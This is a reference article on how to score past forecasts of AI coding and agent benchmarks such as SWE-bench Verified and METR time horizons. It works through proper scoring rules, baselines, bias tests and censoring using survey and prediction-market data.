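# Scoring past forecasts of AI coding and agent milestones

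## What is forecast, and when a forecast comes due

Forecasts of AI coding and agent milestones are predictions about what AI systems will be able to do with computers by a given date, such as repair software, operate ordinary applications or finish long tasks without human help. A milestone is a stated task or test score that an AI system either has or has not reached by that date. An agent is a language model with access to tools, such as a command line or a web browser, that let it work through a task in many steps. AI researchers, panels of experienced forecasters, online crowds and individual writers have published such predictions since 2016. Enough of the dates have now passed to compare the predictions with events and check whether AI progressed faster or slower than people expected.

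Scoring a forecast requires a ruling on what happened. Forecasters call this ruling the question's resolution, and the written rules behind it the resolution criteria.

### One forecast from question to outcome

In late 2024 the website AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, opened a public survey about the year ahead. One question, quoted in *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025), was "What will be the best performance on SWE-bench Verified by December 31st 2025?" SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 software repair tasks, and the score is the percentage an AI system gets right.

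The survey ran from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025. During December the best score rose from 55% to 62%, and OpenAI announced 71.7% for its unreleased model o3. Binksmith and colleagues did not count the o3 figure, because OpenAI had taken the best of five attempts at each repair. They accepted only single attempts, because an engineer fixing a real bug usually cannot see the hidden tests and pick the attempt that passes them.

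According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, 378 people answered this question. The group forecast was 88%, which is the median of the respondents' own medians, as AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* explains. When the question came due on 31 December 2025, the best accepted score was 80.9%, so the forecast was about 7 points too high. AI systems later passed 88%. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, a page of independent test runs, lists Claude Opus 5 at 97.0% as of 1 September 2026. Later scores do not change the resolution, which depends only on the best accepted score on 31 December 2025.

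The choice of source could have reversed the verdict. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts performance on SWE-bench Verified at "close to 100%" for 2025, but its chart shows scores as a percentage of a human baseline, not the share of repairs completed. Anyone who compared the respondents' 88% with that figure would conclude that they had forecast too low a score.

### Three forms of question

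The SWE-bench item fixes a date and leaves the benchmark level open. The same survey also included yes/no questions with a deadline, such as whether OpenAI would report, by the end of 2025, a model rated "Medium" or higher for autonomy on its own risk scale, before safeguards. The median probability was 65%. A yes/no question can come due before its deadline if the answer is yes, and this one did when OpenAI's o3-mini reached that rating within months.

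A third form of forecast fixes the milestone and leaves the date open. *When will models hit 90% on SWE-Bench (Verified Version)* (2024), a question on the forecasting platform Metaculus, is nearly the reverse of the survey item. In September 2025, the estimate from its 15 forecasters was 7 January 2026. That date passed without a 90% score, and the best result was still 80.9% in February 2026, according to OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*.

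Survey designers ask about dates in two ways. In a fixed-probability question, they name a probability, usually 10%, 50% or 90%, and respondents give the year by which the milestone is that likely. In a fixed-year question, they name a number of years, and respondents give the probability that the milestone will occur within that time. Binksmith and colleagues used a fixed-probability question when they asked for the year by which there is a 50% chance that machines will outdo human workers at every cognitive task.

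Answers to fixed-probability and fixed-year questions are points on the same curve of probability against date. In Metaculus' *When will models hit 75% on SWE-Bench* (2024), nine forecasters together gave a 25% chance of a 75% score by 23 February 2025, a 50% chance by 29 July 2025, and a 75% chance by 28 September 2026. These are fixed-probability answers. On the same curve, the fixed-year answer for the end of 2025 is between 50% and 75%. A person who answers the two kinds of question separately may give numbers that fit no single curve.

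Some published percentages are not probabilities of the event. *Introducing LEAP* announced an expert panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute. A commenter on the announcement objected that the institute had presented a predicted share of votes as the probability of a scenario, and the institute changed the wording of its report.

Date forecasts also come due unevenly. Suppose one forecaster names 2024 for a milestone, another names 2040, and no system has reached it by October 2026. The 2024 forecast is already wrong, although nobody can yet say by how many years, and the 2040 forecast is still open. If a system had reached the milestone in 2025, the first forecast would have been too early and the second too late. A forecast can be shown to be too late as soon as a system reaches the milestone before the forecast date, but nobody can show that it was too early until that date has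 passed. Statisticians call the missing outcome dates censored. A tally that counts only milestones already reached will make forecasters look more conservative than they were.

### The measures that recur

Most of the forecasts that can be checked refer to a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of marking them.

Each task in SWE-bench Verified gives an AI system a bug report from one of 12 open-source Python projects, along with the project's code, which the system edits to fix the bug. One report describes a function in the mathematics library SymPy that crashes on the expression (2*x)/(x-1). According to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), a fix is correct if the tests that failed because of the bug now pass and the tests that passed before still pass. The system cannot see either set of tests. Developers who screened the tasks estimated that fewer than one in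 ten would take an engineer more than an hour.

*OSWorld* (2024) tests everyday computer use with 369 tasks on a real operating system. A typical instruction, quoted in a review by Epoch AI, is to duplicate the last two slides of a presentation. A script checks the machine's final state, regardless of the steps the agent took. Computer science students completed 72.4% of the tasks, with a median time of about two minutes.

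Cybench (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) consists of 40 professional "capture the flag" exercises, in which the solver breaks into a deliberately vulnerable system and retrieves a secret string, the flag. In one exercise, the agent must find a leaked administrator password and then exploit a flaw in the check on one-time passcodes. An agent succeeds if it produces the flag, and forecasts usually refer to the setting without hints. The fastest human teams took from 2 minutes to almost 25 hours per exercise.

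RE-Bench comes from METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do on their own. The benchmark has seven open-ended machine-learning problems, such as making graphics-processor code run faster. On each problem, the starting code scores 0 and an expert's reference solution scores 1, so a system that improves on the expert's solution scores above 1. A system's overall score is its average across the problems.

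*LiveCodeBench Pro* (Zheng, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) collects problems from programming contests as the contests take place, and a program passes if it handles every hidden test case. The benchmark classes a problem as Hard if its difficulty rating exceeds 3000, so a contestant would need a rating above 3000 to have an even chance of solving it. More than 99.9% of participants fail such problems, and in June 2025 every model the team tested scored 0% on them.

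METR's time horizon instead converts success rates into a length of time. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, timed human experts on a range of mostly software tasks and ran AI models on the same tasks. Models fail more often as tasks get longer, so a curve fitted to the results gives the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. For o3, this 50% time horizon was around 110 minutes. That is how long the task takes a human expert, and it doesn't indicate how long the model runs. The horizon is much shorter at an 80% success rate, as *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) points out, so a forecast has to specify the success rate.

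Equal multiples of the time horizon are not equally hard to achieve, which matters to anyone who scores a forecast by counting doublings. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the measure on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of the time humans take. They found that difficulty hardly changes between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

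Model developers announce many of the headline scores themselves, and their test set-ups differ. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* notes that OpenAI tested GPT-5 on 477 of the 500 tasks, while Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 489; Epoch AI's own runs use 484. SWE-bench's makers also keep a leaderboard, with a general ranking of whole systems and a narrower one for comparing the underlying models. Independent results can be lower than a developer's. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, OpenAI reported about 25% for o3, while Epoch AI's best result was nearer 19%. A forecast that is a few points off may be right or wrong depending on whose score counts under the question's rules.

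### Who forecasts, and for what reward

The AI researchers' forecasts in these records come mostly from surveys. Organisers choose the researchers for their knowledge of the field and usually don't reward them for accuracy. Superforecasters are people who were among the most accurate in earlier forecasting tournaments, and their knowledge of the subject varies.

People who answer open surveys select themselves. AI Digest found the 421 respondents to its survey mainly through social media and a newsletter. Epoch AI describes them as fairly junior, with most expecting human-level machine intelligence within fifteen years or so. Their reward was a place on a public leaderboard, though Eli Lifland, who resolved the questions and chose the scoring method, kept his own entry anonymous. A leaderboard place doesn't guarantee that respondents will take much care over each answer. Some forecast RE-Bench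 scores above 1.82, which Epoch AI calculates as the highest average the seven tasks allow.

Traders on a prediction market buy and sell shares in outcomes, and profit when they spot a wrong price. They can sell before the question resolves, so they are rewarded partly for predicting other traders. The market site Manifold listed the survey item as *What will be the best performance on SWE-bench Verified*, split into score bands. Traders bet play money, but could win cash in a sweepstakes version.

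Groups can differ widely on an identically worded question about SWE-bench. Five forecasters on Metaculus' *What will be the best performance on SWE-bench Verified* had a median of 79.8% in December 2024. Two months later, ten people in a group run by Harvard's AI Safety Student Team had a median of 94.2% on the same wording (Metaculus, 2025). Both groups were small, so the closeness of the first median to 80.9% is weak evidence of skill.

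### Too slow and too fast

A forecast is too slow if the forecaster expected slower progress than occurred, and too fast if the forecaster expected faster progress. These terms are less ambiguous than "underestimate", which can describe either error. A forecast that underestimates a score is too slow, but one that underestimates a milestone's date is too fast.

| Form of question | Leans too slow | Leans too fast |
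|---|---|---|
| Yes/no by a date | Low probability, and it happened | High probability, and it did not happen |
| Date of a milestone | Later than the actual date | Earlier than the actual date |
| Benchmark level at a date | Below the actual level | Above the actual level |

A benchmark forecast that is too low is the same error as a date forecast that is too late, because the best score so far can never fall. The survey's median forecast for Cybench at the end of 2025 was 62%, and the outcome was 82%. The best score had therefore passed 62% before 31 December 2025, so a forecaster who had named that day as the date for 62% would have been too late. The SWE-bench forecast of 88% for the same day had the opposite error. It was too high, so naming that day as the date for 88% would have been too early.

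Yes/no questions need more caution. Someone who gives a 30% chance to an event that then happens has not clearly made a mistake, since such events should happen about three times in ten. Only a collection of these forecasts can show whether the probabilities tend to be too high or too low.

### Bias and accuracy

Bias and accuracy are measured separately. Bias is the average of the errors with their signs kept, so misses in opposite directions cancel, while accuracy is judged by the average size of the errors. A forecaster who is 20 points too high on one benchmark and 20 too low on the next has no bias on average, but is much less accurate than one who is always 3 points too low and so consistently underestimates progress. The two survey items above were about 7 points too high and 20 too low, so their average error is roughly 6 points on the slow side and the average size of their errors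 is about 14 points.

Forecasters can also be scored on calibration, the agreement between their stated probabilities and how often the predicted events happen. Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher, writes on her blog Planned Obsolescence that she is about 80% sure of each of five predictions about AI abilities at the end of 2026, so she expects four to come true. Some respondents to the 2025 survey gave ranges that they thought 80% likely to contain the outcome. On SWE-bench Verified, 87% of those ranges contained it, even though the group's median forecast predicted faster progress than occurred, while on Cybench only 70% did.

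Bias is the harder of the two to establish from a short record. Epoch AI observes that scores on the survey's benchmarks tend to rise together, perhaps because one underlying ability drives them all. A single strong year for AI can make forecasts on several benchmarks too slow at once, so five misses in the same direction from one year are much weaker evidence of bias than five from different years.

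## How to score dates, probabilities and benchmark levels

A scoring rule turns a forecast and its outcome into a number. The average score over many questions measures a forecaster's accuracy and allows comparison with another forecaster or a simple rule of thumb. The right formula depends on whether the forecast is a probability, a single value such as a median, or a distribution of dates or benchmark scores.

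### Probabilities

For a yes/no question, the Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability p and the outcome o, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

Brier score = (p − o)²

A lower Brier score is better. The median forecast in the 2025 survey gave a 65% chance that OpenAI would report a model rated "Medium" or higher for autonomy. OpenAI did report one, so the forecast scores (0.65 − 1)² = 0.12. Without such a report, it would have scored 0.65² = 0.42. A forecast of 50% scores 0.25 whatever the outcome.

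The Brier score comes from weather forecasting. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, tried it on ten forecasts of rain. His version adds the squared errors for rain and for no rain, so it runs from 0 to 2 and is twice the modern figure for a yes/no question. The forecasts scored 0.19, or about 0.10 on the modern scale. Scores from different papers are comparable only if the papers use the same version.

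The log score is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened:

Log score = ln(p) if the event happened, ln(1 − p) if it did not

Higher scores are better, and a perfect forecast scores 0. The 65% forecast scores ln(0.65) = −0.43, and would have scored ln(0.35) = −1.05 if the answer had been no.

The two scores differ most in how heavily they penalise confident mistakes. Suppose an event happens after one forecaster gave it 10% and another gave it 1%. Their Brier scores are fairly close, at 0.81 and 0.98, but their log scores are −2.3 and −4.6. A third forecaster who said 0% would have a log score of minus infinity, and no number of good forecasts could make up for it. Organisers therefore need to tell forecasters in advance how they will score a 0% forecast.

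### Proper scores

A scoring rule is proper if forecasters can expect their best score by stating what they believe. It is strictly proper if any other answer gives them a worse expected score. The standard treatment is *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005), a technical report whose journal version appeared in 2007. The Brier and log scores are both strictly proper.

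The table shows the score a forecaster can expect for four different answers if she believes an event has a 70% chance. The last column uses the unsquared distance between probability and outcome.

| Stated probability | Expected Brier score (lower is better) | Expected log score (higher is better) | Expected absolute error (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | −0.69 | 0.50 |
| 70% | 0.21 | −0.61 | 0.42 |
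| 90% | 0.25 | −0.76 | 0.34 |
| 100% | 0.30 | −∞ | 0.30 |

A forecaster who believes a milestone has a 70% chance of being met gets her best expected Brier or log score by answering 70%. Her expected absolute error is lowest if she answers 100%, so absolute error is an improper way to score probabilities.

An improper scoring rule can give the best score to a forecast that is far too confident. Gneiting and Raftery used 16,015 records of two-day forecasts of air pressure over the Pacific Northwest. Each forecast was a bell curve centred on the average of five runs of a weather model, and they looked for the width of curve that scored best. The actual errors were about 1.55 times as large as the spread of the five runs suggested. Under four proper scores, the best curves were between 1.6 and 2.4 times as wide as that spread. Under an improper score based on the height of the curve at the observed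 pressure, the best curve was only 0.05 times as wide as the spread, which would have expressed near-certainty despite much larger errors.

Even a proper score encourages honesty only in people who want a good expected score. A respondent who wants to finish first among several hundred may do better with an extreme answer that usually scores badly but occasionally wins.

### Benchmark levels and dates

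Forecasts of benchmark scores usually come as quantiles. A median is the 50% quantile, and a forecaster's 90% quantile is the value that she thinks the outcome has a 90% chance of staying below. The quantile loss, also called the pinball loss, scores one such value. For a quantile at level a, a forecast q and an outcome x:

Quantile loss = a × (x − q) if x is at or above q, and (1 − a) × (q − x) if x is below q

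The survey's median for SWE-bench Verified was 88% and the outcome was 80.9%, so the quantile loss is 0.5 × 7.1 = 3.55 points. Suppose one respondent's 90% quantile was 95%. The outcome fell 14.1 points below it, as she expected, so the loss is only 0.1 × 14.1 = 1.4. If her 90% quantile had been 75%, the outcome would have been 5.9 points above it, and the loss would have been 0.9 × 5.9 = 5.3. Each point above a 90% quantile adds nine times as much loss as each point below it, so she minimizes her expected loss by choosing the value that she thinks the outcome has a 90% chance of falling below. Gneiting and Raftery prove that this rule is proper. At the median, the loss is half the absolute error, so absolute error is a fair way to compare medians, though a bad way to compare probabilities.

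A range's score should account for its width. If ranges were scored only on whether they contained the outcome, a respondent could give 0% to 100% on every benchmark and never miss. Gneiting and Raftery's interval score starts with the width and adds a penalty when the outcome falls outside the range. For an 80% range, the penalty is ten times the size of the miss. On SWE-bench Verified, a range from 75% to 95% would have contained the outcome and scored 20, its width. A range from 82% to 92% would have missed by 1.1 points and scored 10 + 11 = 21, which is slightly worse.

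The continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, scores the whole distribution. *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) credits it to a 1976 paper by Matheson and Winkler. For every possible value y, the forecast distribution F gives a probability that the outcome will be at or below y. The CRPS takes the Brier score of each of those probabilities and adds them all up:

CRPS = ∫ (F(y) − 1{x ≤ y})² dy

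The term 1{x ≤ y} is 1 if the outcome x is at or below y, and 0 otherwise. Suppose a forecaster gives a 50% chance to a score of exactly 80% and a 50% chance to exactly 90%, and the outcome is 80.9%. Her cumulative probability is 0.5 between 80 and 90, so her squared error is 0.25 throughout that range and zero elsewhere. The CRPS is 0.25 × 10 = 2.5 percentage points. For a forecaster who names one value with certainty, the CRPS is the absolute error, so someone who said 88% would score 7.1. The CRPS has the same unit as the quantity being forecast, which is percentage points for a benchmark and years for a date.

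Unlike the log score, the CRPS gives credit for near misses. For example, suppose two forecasters each put 5% probability on the band of benchmark scores where the outcome fell. The first put the remaining 95% on the next band up, and the second put it on benchmark scores near 100%. Their log scores are equal, but the first has a much better CRPS.

### Turning a survey answer into a probability

Surveys of AI researchers often ask for dates, but the Brier score needs a probability. A question from a 2016 survey shows how to convert between them. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports that 36 machine-learning researchers estimated when AI would be able to "write concise, efficient, human-readable Python code to implement simple algorithms like quicksort", a standard method for sorting a list. Among those who answered in the fixed-probability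 form, the median dates for a 10%, 50% and 90% chance were 3, 10 and 20 years after the survey.

Levermore (2023), writing for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, scored the survey in February 2023, about six and a half years after it took place. The survey counted a task as feasible if a well-resourced laboratory could build the system in less than a year. Levermore therefore subtracted a year for building and used the probability the researchers had given each milestone at 5.5 years.

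For the Python item, 5.5 years lies between the 10% date and the 50% date. Linear interpolation assumes that the probability rises evenly between the two:

10% + 40% × (5.5 − 3) / (10 − 3) = 24%

Levermore instead rounded down to the probability given for the latest date that had passed, which gives 10%. The choice greatly changes the Brier score.

| Method | Probability at 5.5 years | Brier score if yes | Brier score if no |
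|---|---|---|---|
| Linear interpolation | 24% | 0.57 | 0.06 |
| Rounding down | 10% | 0.81 | 0.01 |

As Levermore warns, rounding down makes the researchers look more conservative than they were and penalises them unfairly on milestones that AI systems reached, but it improves their scores on milestones that the systems did not reach. For items like this one, rounding down worsens their overall score only if more than about 17% of the items come true.

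Grace and colleagues fitted a gamma distribution, a flexible family of smooth curves for waiting times, to each respondent's three answers and then averaged the curves. A gamma curve fitted to the dates 3, 10 and 20 gives about 23% at 5.5 years, almost the same as linear interpolation. How the individual answers are combined matters more. The average of the respondents' curves for the Python item, which also includes people who answered in the fixed-year form, reaches 50% at 8.2 years instead of 10. With 8.2 as the middle date and the other two dates unchanged, linear interpolation gives 29% at 5.5 years.

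The form of the question can matter even more. In one survey, according to Levermore, researchers who named a date gave a median of 10 years for an even chance that AI could write a top-40 song, while those who gave a probability for 10 years said 27.5%. If AI reaches that milestone within the ten years, the Brier score is 0.25 for the first answer and 0.53 for the second. The effect was just as strong in 2023. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, found that the wait for an even chance of machines outdoing workers at every task was 17 years when researchers named a date and 34 when they gave a probability. Grace, Stewart and colleagues do not know which form is more accurate and give both equal weight. Scoring only one form, as Levermore did, leaves out half of the survey.

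A scorer who knows when a system first reached the milestone does not need to interpolate. The scorer can instead score each answer at its own date, with the 10% probability scored at three years, the 50% at ten and, eventually, the 90% at twenty. This also avoids a mismatch that Levermore acknowledges in his method, where he compared a 10% chance of success within three years with what had happened by 2023.

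### Baselines

A Brier score of 0.21 or an error of 7 points means little unless it is compared with the result of a simpler method on the same questions. The two usual baselines are no change and a continuation of the recent trend.

On SWE-bench Verified, the best accepted score at the end of December 2024 was 62%. A baseline forecast of no change would have missed the outcome of 80.9% by 18.9 points, while the survey's median missed by 7.1. The usual summary is a skill score, which for errors is one minus the forecaster's error divided by the baseline's. A skill of 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than the baseline, and a negative value is worse. The survey's median has a skill of 1 − 7.1/18.9 = 0.62.

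A trend baseline requires more decisions, because the scorer must choose a period and a scale. The best score rose by 7 points during December 2024, and a straight line at that rate reaches an impossible 146% a year later. A straight line in log-odds avoids this problem, because the log-odds of a score p, ln(p / (1 − p)), can rise without limit while p stays below 100%. Based on the same month, that line reaches 98%, which is 17 points too high. The survey's forecast was closer than either line, but a trend based on a single month is easy to beat. The scorer should fix the period and the scale before the outcome is known. If he chose them afterwards, he could probably find one line that beats the forecasters and another that loses to them.

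For yes/no milestones, a baseline that gives every milestone the same probability is better than "no change", which would mean a probability of zero. Under the log score, a forecast of zero gets an infinite penalty if the milestone is reached. Brier used a constant probability as the baseline for his ten rain forecasts. It rained on three of the ten occasions, so a constant forecast of 30% would have scored 0.42 on his scale, while the actual forecasts scored 0.19. He noted that a forecaster would not know the 30% in advance and would have to estimate it from past weather. An estimate of 20% would have scored 0.44.

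By the same check, the researchers in the 2016 survey did about as well as a well-chosen constant forecast. Levermore gives their median answers a Brier score of 0.21, compared with 0.25 for answering 50% every time and 0.33 for answering at random. By his count, AI systems had reached 10 of the 32 milestones, so a constant forecast of 31% would also have scored 0.21. Nobody knew the best constant in 2016, but 20% and 40% would still have scored 0.23 and 0.22.

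Gneiting and Raftery warn that average scores are directly comparable only when the forecasters answered exactly the same questions, because some sets of questions are easier than others. They also warn that skill scores are generally improper, even when they are based on a proper score, so a forecaster may score better by reporting probabilities that differ from her beliefs. For skill scores based on the Brier score, this advantage becomes negligible as the number of independent forecasts grows.

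### Testing for bias

None of these scores shows which way a forecaster was wrong. One test for bias uses each outcome's percentile, which is the probability that the forecaster gave to results at or below it. If the forecasts are calibrated, the percentiles spread evenly from 0 to 100. A cluster of high percentiles for benchmark scores means that the forecasts predicted progress that was too slow. A cluster of low percentiles for dates means the same, because the milestones came earlier than expected. Clusters at both ends suggest that the forecast ranges were too narrow, not that the forecasts were biased.

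When forecasters give only medians, a scorer can count how many outcomes fall above them, which should be about half. If eight out of ten benchmark scores are above their medians, the forecasters seem to have underestimated progress, but ten independent, unbiased forecasts would produce a split at least that uneven, in either direction, about 11% of the time.

For yes/no questions, the scorer adds up the probabilities and compares the total with the number of events that happened. Levermore estimated that the 2016 answers implied that about 9 milestones would be met, and he counted 10 that were. Even if the milestones were independent, chance would typically move the count by about 2 in either direction, so a gap of 1 is no evidence of bias.

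The pace ratio measures the size of a bias. It is the gain that occurred divided by the gain that the forecaster expected, so a value above 1 means that the forecast was too slow:

Pace ratio = (outcome − starting value) / (forecast − starting value)

The result depends on the starting value and the scale. The table shows the result for the SWE-bench Verified forecast of 88%, where the outcome was 80.9%, using three possible starting values: the best scores at the start and end of December 2024, and the o3 score that the survey's organisers did not count.

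| Starting value | Pace ratio in percentage points | Pace ratio in log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| 62% | 0.73 | 0.63 |
| 71.7% | 0.56 | 0.48 |

All six figures are below 1, so the forecast was too fast under every one of these choices. The size of the error is much less certain, because AI progress on this benchmark was 48% to 78% of the expected pace, depending on the choice.

Log-odds give lower ratios here because they give more weight to each percentage point near 100%. A rise from 90% to 95% halves the number of failures, and in log-odds it is as large as a rise from 50% to about 68%. The survey forecast a rise to 88%, and the missing 7 points were among the hardest to gain. Percentage points suit a reader who cares about the number of repairs completed. Log-odds are better for comparing progress at different parts of the scale, though they exaggerate small differences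 near 100%, where a few faulty tasks can decide the score.

The ratio also becomes unstable when the forecaster expected little change. The survey's Cybench forecast was 62% and the outcome was 82%, a miss of 20 points regardless of the starting value. But the pace ratio would be 42/22 = 1.9 from a starting value of 40%, and 32/12 = 2.7 from 50%.

Time horizons need a logarithmic scale too. Suppose a forecaster expects the horizon to grow from one hour to four, and it grows to eight. The pace ratio is 7/3 = 2.3 if growth is measured in hours, but 3/2 = 1.5 if it is measured in doublings. Doublings are still an imperfect unit, since Nguyen and Fithian found that some are much harder to achieve than others. Pace ratios should also be averaged on a logarithmic scale. If one forecast was too slow by a factor of two and another was too fast by a factor of two, their ratios are 2 and 0.5. The ordinary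 average of 1.25 suggests a bias where none exists, while the geometric mean is 1.

Another way to test for bias is to multiply every date by the same factor and score the forecasts again. If earlier dates score better, the original dates were too late, and if later dates score better, they were too early. Levermore multiplied and divided all the 2016 dates by 1.2 and by 1.5, and found that the original dates scored best.

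Interpolation also affects this test. Dividing the dates for the Python item by 1.5 gives 2, 6.7 and 13.3 years, and linear interpolation at 5.5 years gives 40% instead of 24%. Multiplying them by 1.5 gives 14%. If the outcome is yes, the Brier score improves to 0.36 with the earlier dates and worsens to 0.74 with the later ones. Rounding down gives 10% in all three cases, so the item has no effect on the test. Another milestone, with its 50% date at seven years, would jump from 10% to 50% when the dates move earlier. Levermore's comparison therefore depends heavily on the few milestones whose dates cross 5.5 years, and a rerun with interpolation would be more informative.

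### Milestones that have not happened yet

Date forecasts are also hard to score because many milestones are still open at the time of scoring. Suppose forecasters give each of 100 milestones a median of 10 years, as the researchers in 2016 did for nearly half of their items. Suppose also that they are perfectly calibrated and that waiting times are exponential, meaning the chance of success in the coming year stays the same until the milestone is reached. The share of milestones reached within t years is then 1 − 2^(−t/10).

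After five years, that share is 29%. The forecasters are unbiased, but a scorer who looks only at the 29 or so milestones reached will find that every one came before its median date. These milestones arrived after 2.4 years on average, so the forecasts seem 7.6 years too late. This happens because the scorer has left out the 71 milestones that are still open, which would balance the early ones. The distortion shrinks slowly. After 20 years, AI systems will have reached 75 of the milestones, and two-thirds of those will have come before their medians.

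The remedy is to score every milestone at a fixed cut-off date, including those still open. The forecasters gave each milestone a 29% chance of being reached within five years. About 29 of the 100 were, so the test correctly finds no bias. Forecasters who had given medians of 20 years would have expected only 16 by then, and the same test would show that their forecasts were too late. Their expected Brier score would be 0.225, compared with 0.207 for the calibrated group. Bias is much easier to see in the count than in the Brier score, because the Brier score also depends on chance in individual outcomes.

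Medical statisticians have dealt with this problem for decades, since many patients are still alive when a study ends. *The Brier Score under Administrative Censoring* (Kvamme and Borgan, 2019) covers the case where the scorer knows the last observation date for every item, as with AI forecasts. At a five-year horizon, for example, its score includes only items with a full five years of observation, whether or not the event occurred in that time.

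The rule excludes some milestones that AI systems have already reached. A scorer testing five-year forecasts in October 2026 can use the 2016 survey, but not the one from autumn 2023, which has had only three years. The outcomes of the 2023 milestones already reached can't change, but adding them would bias the score. The open ones would have to stay out, so the 2023 survey would contribute only successes and make the researchers seem to have underestimated the pace of progress. Kvamme and Borgan show that a forecaster gets the best score on such a sample by treating every item with too short an observation period as certain to happen. They found a version of this error when predicting when customers would cancel a music streaming service. One model had learned from data that left out customers whose observation ended too soon, so it overestimated cancellations. At long horizons, a common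 version of the Brier score still ranked it above a model that had treated those customers correctly.

Scoring only whether a milestone fell by a single cut-off date ignores when it fell. To use that information, Jonkers, Van Wallendael and colleagues (2026), in *Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data*, keep the forecast distribution up to the cut-off, merge everything later into one outcome, "not yet", and apply an ordinary proper score. With the log score, an open milestone scores the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to "not yet". With the CRPS, the sum over dates stops at the cut-off. For the forecasters with a 10-year median and a five-year cut-off, a milestone that falls after three years has a CRPS of 1.19 years, and one still open has a CRPS of 0.16 years. Neither figure depends on anything after the cut-off, so a forecaster who gave a 10-year median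 and was certain the milestone would fall by year 11 gets no penalty for that certainty yet.

Statisticians have other formulas for observation periods that vary at random, but some can favour worse forecasts. *Proper Scoring Rules for Survival Analysis* (2023) extends the pinball loss, log score, Brier score and ranked probability score to data in which some events have not yet been observed, but proves them proper only under certain conditions. In simulations by Jonkers and colleagues, formulas that took their weights from the forecast being scored sometimes ranked a worse forecast above the true distribution. Zobolas, Sonabend and colleagues (2022), in *When Are Scoring Rules Proper?*, found that a widely used weighted Brier score can become improper when a study ends before every event has happened. The score then favours forecasts that give too little probability to "not yet", which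 for AI milestones would mean dates that are too early. Using the same cut-off throughout avoids this problem and requires no weights.

Zobolas and colleagues also advise having at least 50 to 100 cases for a reliable evaluation. The 2016 survey asked about 32 milestones and the 2023 survey about 39 tasks.

### Benchmarks that rise together

The number of cases overstates the evidence if the outcomes move together. Suppose a forecaster makes errors on n benchmarks, and every pair of errors has the same correlation r. The average error is then as uncertain as it would be with a smaller number of independent benchmarks:

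Effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Five benchmarks with a correlation of 0.6 count as 5 / 3.4, or about 1.5, independent ones. Adding more benchmarks from the same year hardly helps, because a hundred would count as only 1.7 and no number can count as more than 1/r. Weak correlations also matter when the list is long. At a correlation of 0.1, the 32 milestones of the 2016 survey carry about as much information on bias as 8 independent ones.

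A run of misses in the same direction is less surprising when a forecaster's errors are correlated. If she is unbiased, the probability of five such misses in a row is 1 in 16 when her errors are independent, but 1 in 3 when they follow a bell curve with a correlation of 0.5 between each pair.

The correlation between errors is hard to estimate, because it takes several years of forecasts to see how often they move together. A cautious scorer can treat each round of forecasts as one observation and check whether the average error has the same sign in most rounds. Adding respondents doesn't solve the problem, because they are all forecasting the same outcomes. Grace and colleagues put a confidence interval around the 2016 forecast of human-level AI by resampling their respondents 10,000 times. Such an interval indicates how much the group's forecast might change with a different set of researchers,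 but it doesn't account for a breakthrough or a slump that would make nearly all of them wrong in the same direction.

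## Surveys of AI researchers

The longest series of forecasts by AI researchers comes from AI Impacts, a research project that Katja Grace leads. It has surveyed authors from leading machine-learning venues four times. Its paper *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* reports 352 respondents in 2016, 738 in 2022, 2,778 in 2023 and 1,580 in 2024. Only the 2016 forecasts are old enough to score over more than a few years.

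Each respondent in 2016 saw four tasks, drawn at random from a list of 32 that ranged from folding laundry to writing a best-selling novel. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) gives the wording and the median answers. Some respondents estimated when each task would reach fixed probabilities of being feasible, and the others estimated the probability that it would be feasible in 10, 20 and 50 years. A task counted as feasible if a leading laboratory could build the system in less than a year, even if none wanted to.

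### The score after six and a half years

In his February 2023 scoring, Levermore counted a milestone as reached only if someone had publicly disclosed a system that met it, because outsiders rarely know what a laboratory could build if it tried. He expected this rule to undercount. He counted 10 milestones as reached, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 15.

His estimate that the researchers had expected about 9 was rough. He sorted the milestones into bands by eye, gave each band a typical probability and added up the probabilities. Linear interpolation between the published medians gives 9.2, which supports his estimate.

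The Brier score of 0.21 needs more care, because Levermore published two sets of figures. *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"* (Levermore, 2023) reports the earlier set, in which the score is 0.19. Both versions contain small inconsistencies between the summary and the body. The table compares them with the rerun that the previous section called for, which is this reference's own calculation. The rerun uses Levermore's revised rulings but interpolates between the medians instead of rounding down. It assumes that the probability starts from zero at the time of the survey and stays at 90% after the last date.

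| Dates | Earlier version | Revised version | With interpolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times later | 0.26 or 0.27 | 0.26 or 0.27 | 0.23 |
| 1.2 times later | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| As the researchers gave them | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| 1.2 times sooner | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.22 |
| 1.5 times sooner | 0.26 or 0.27 | 0.29 | 0.25 |

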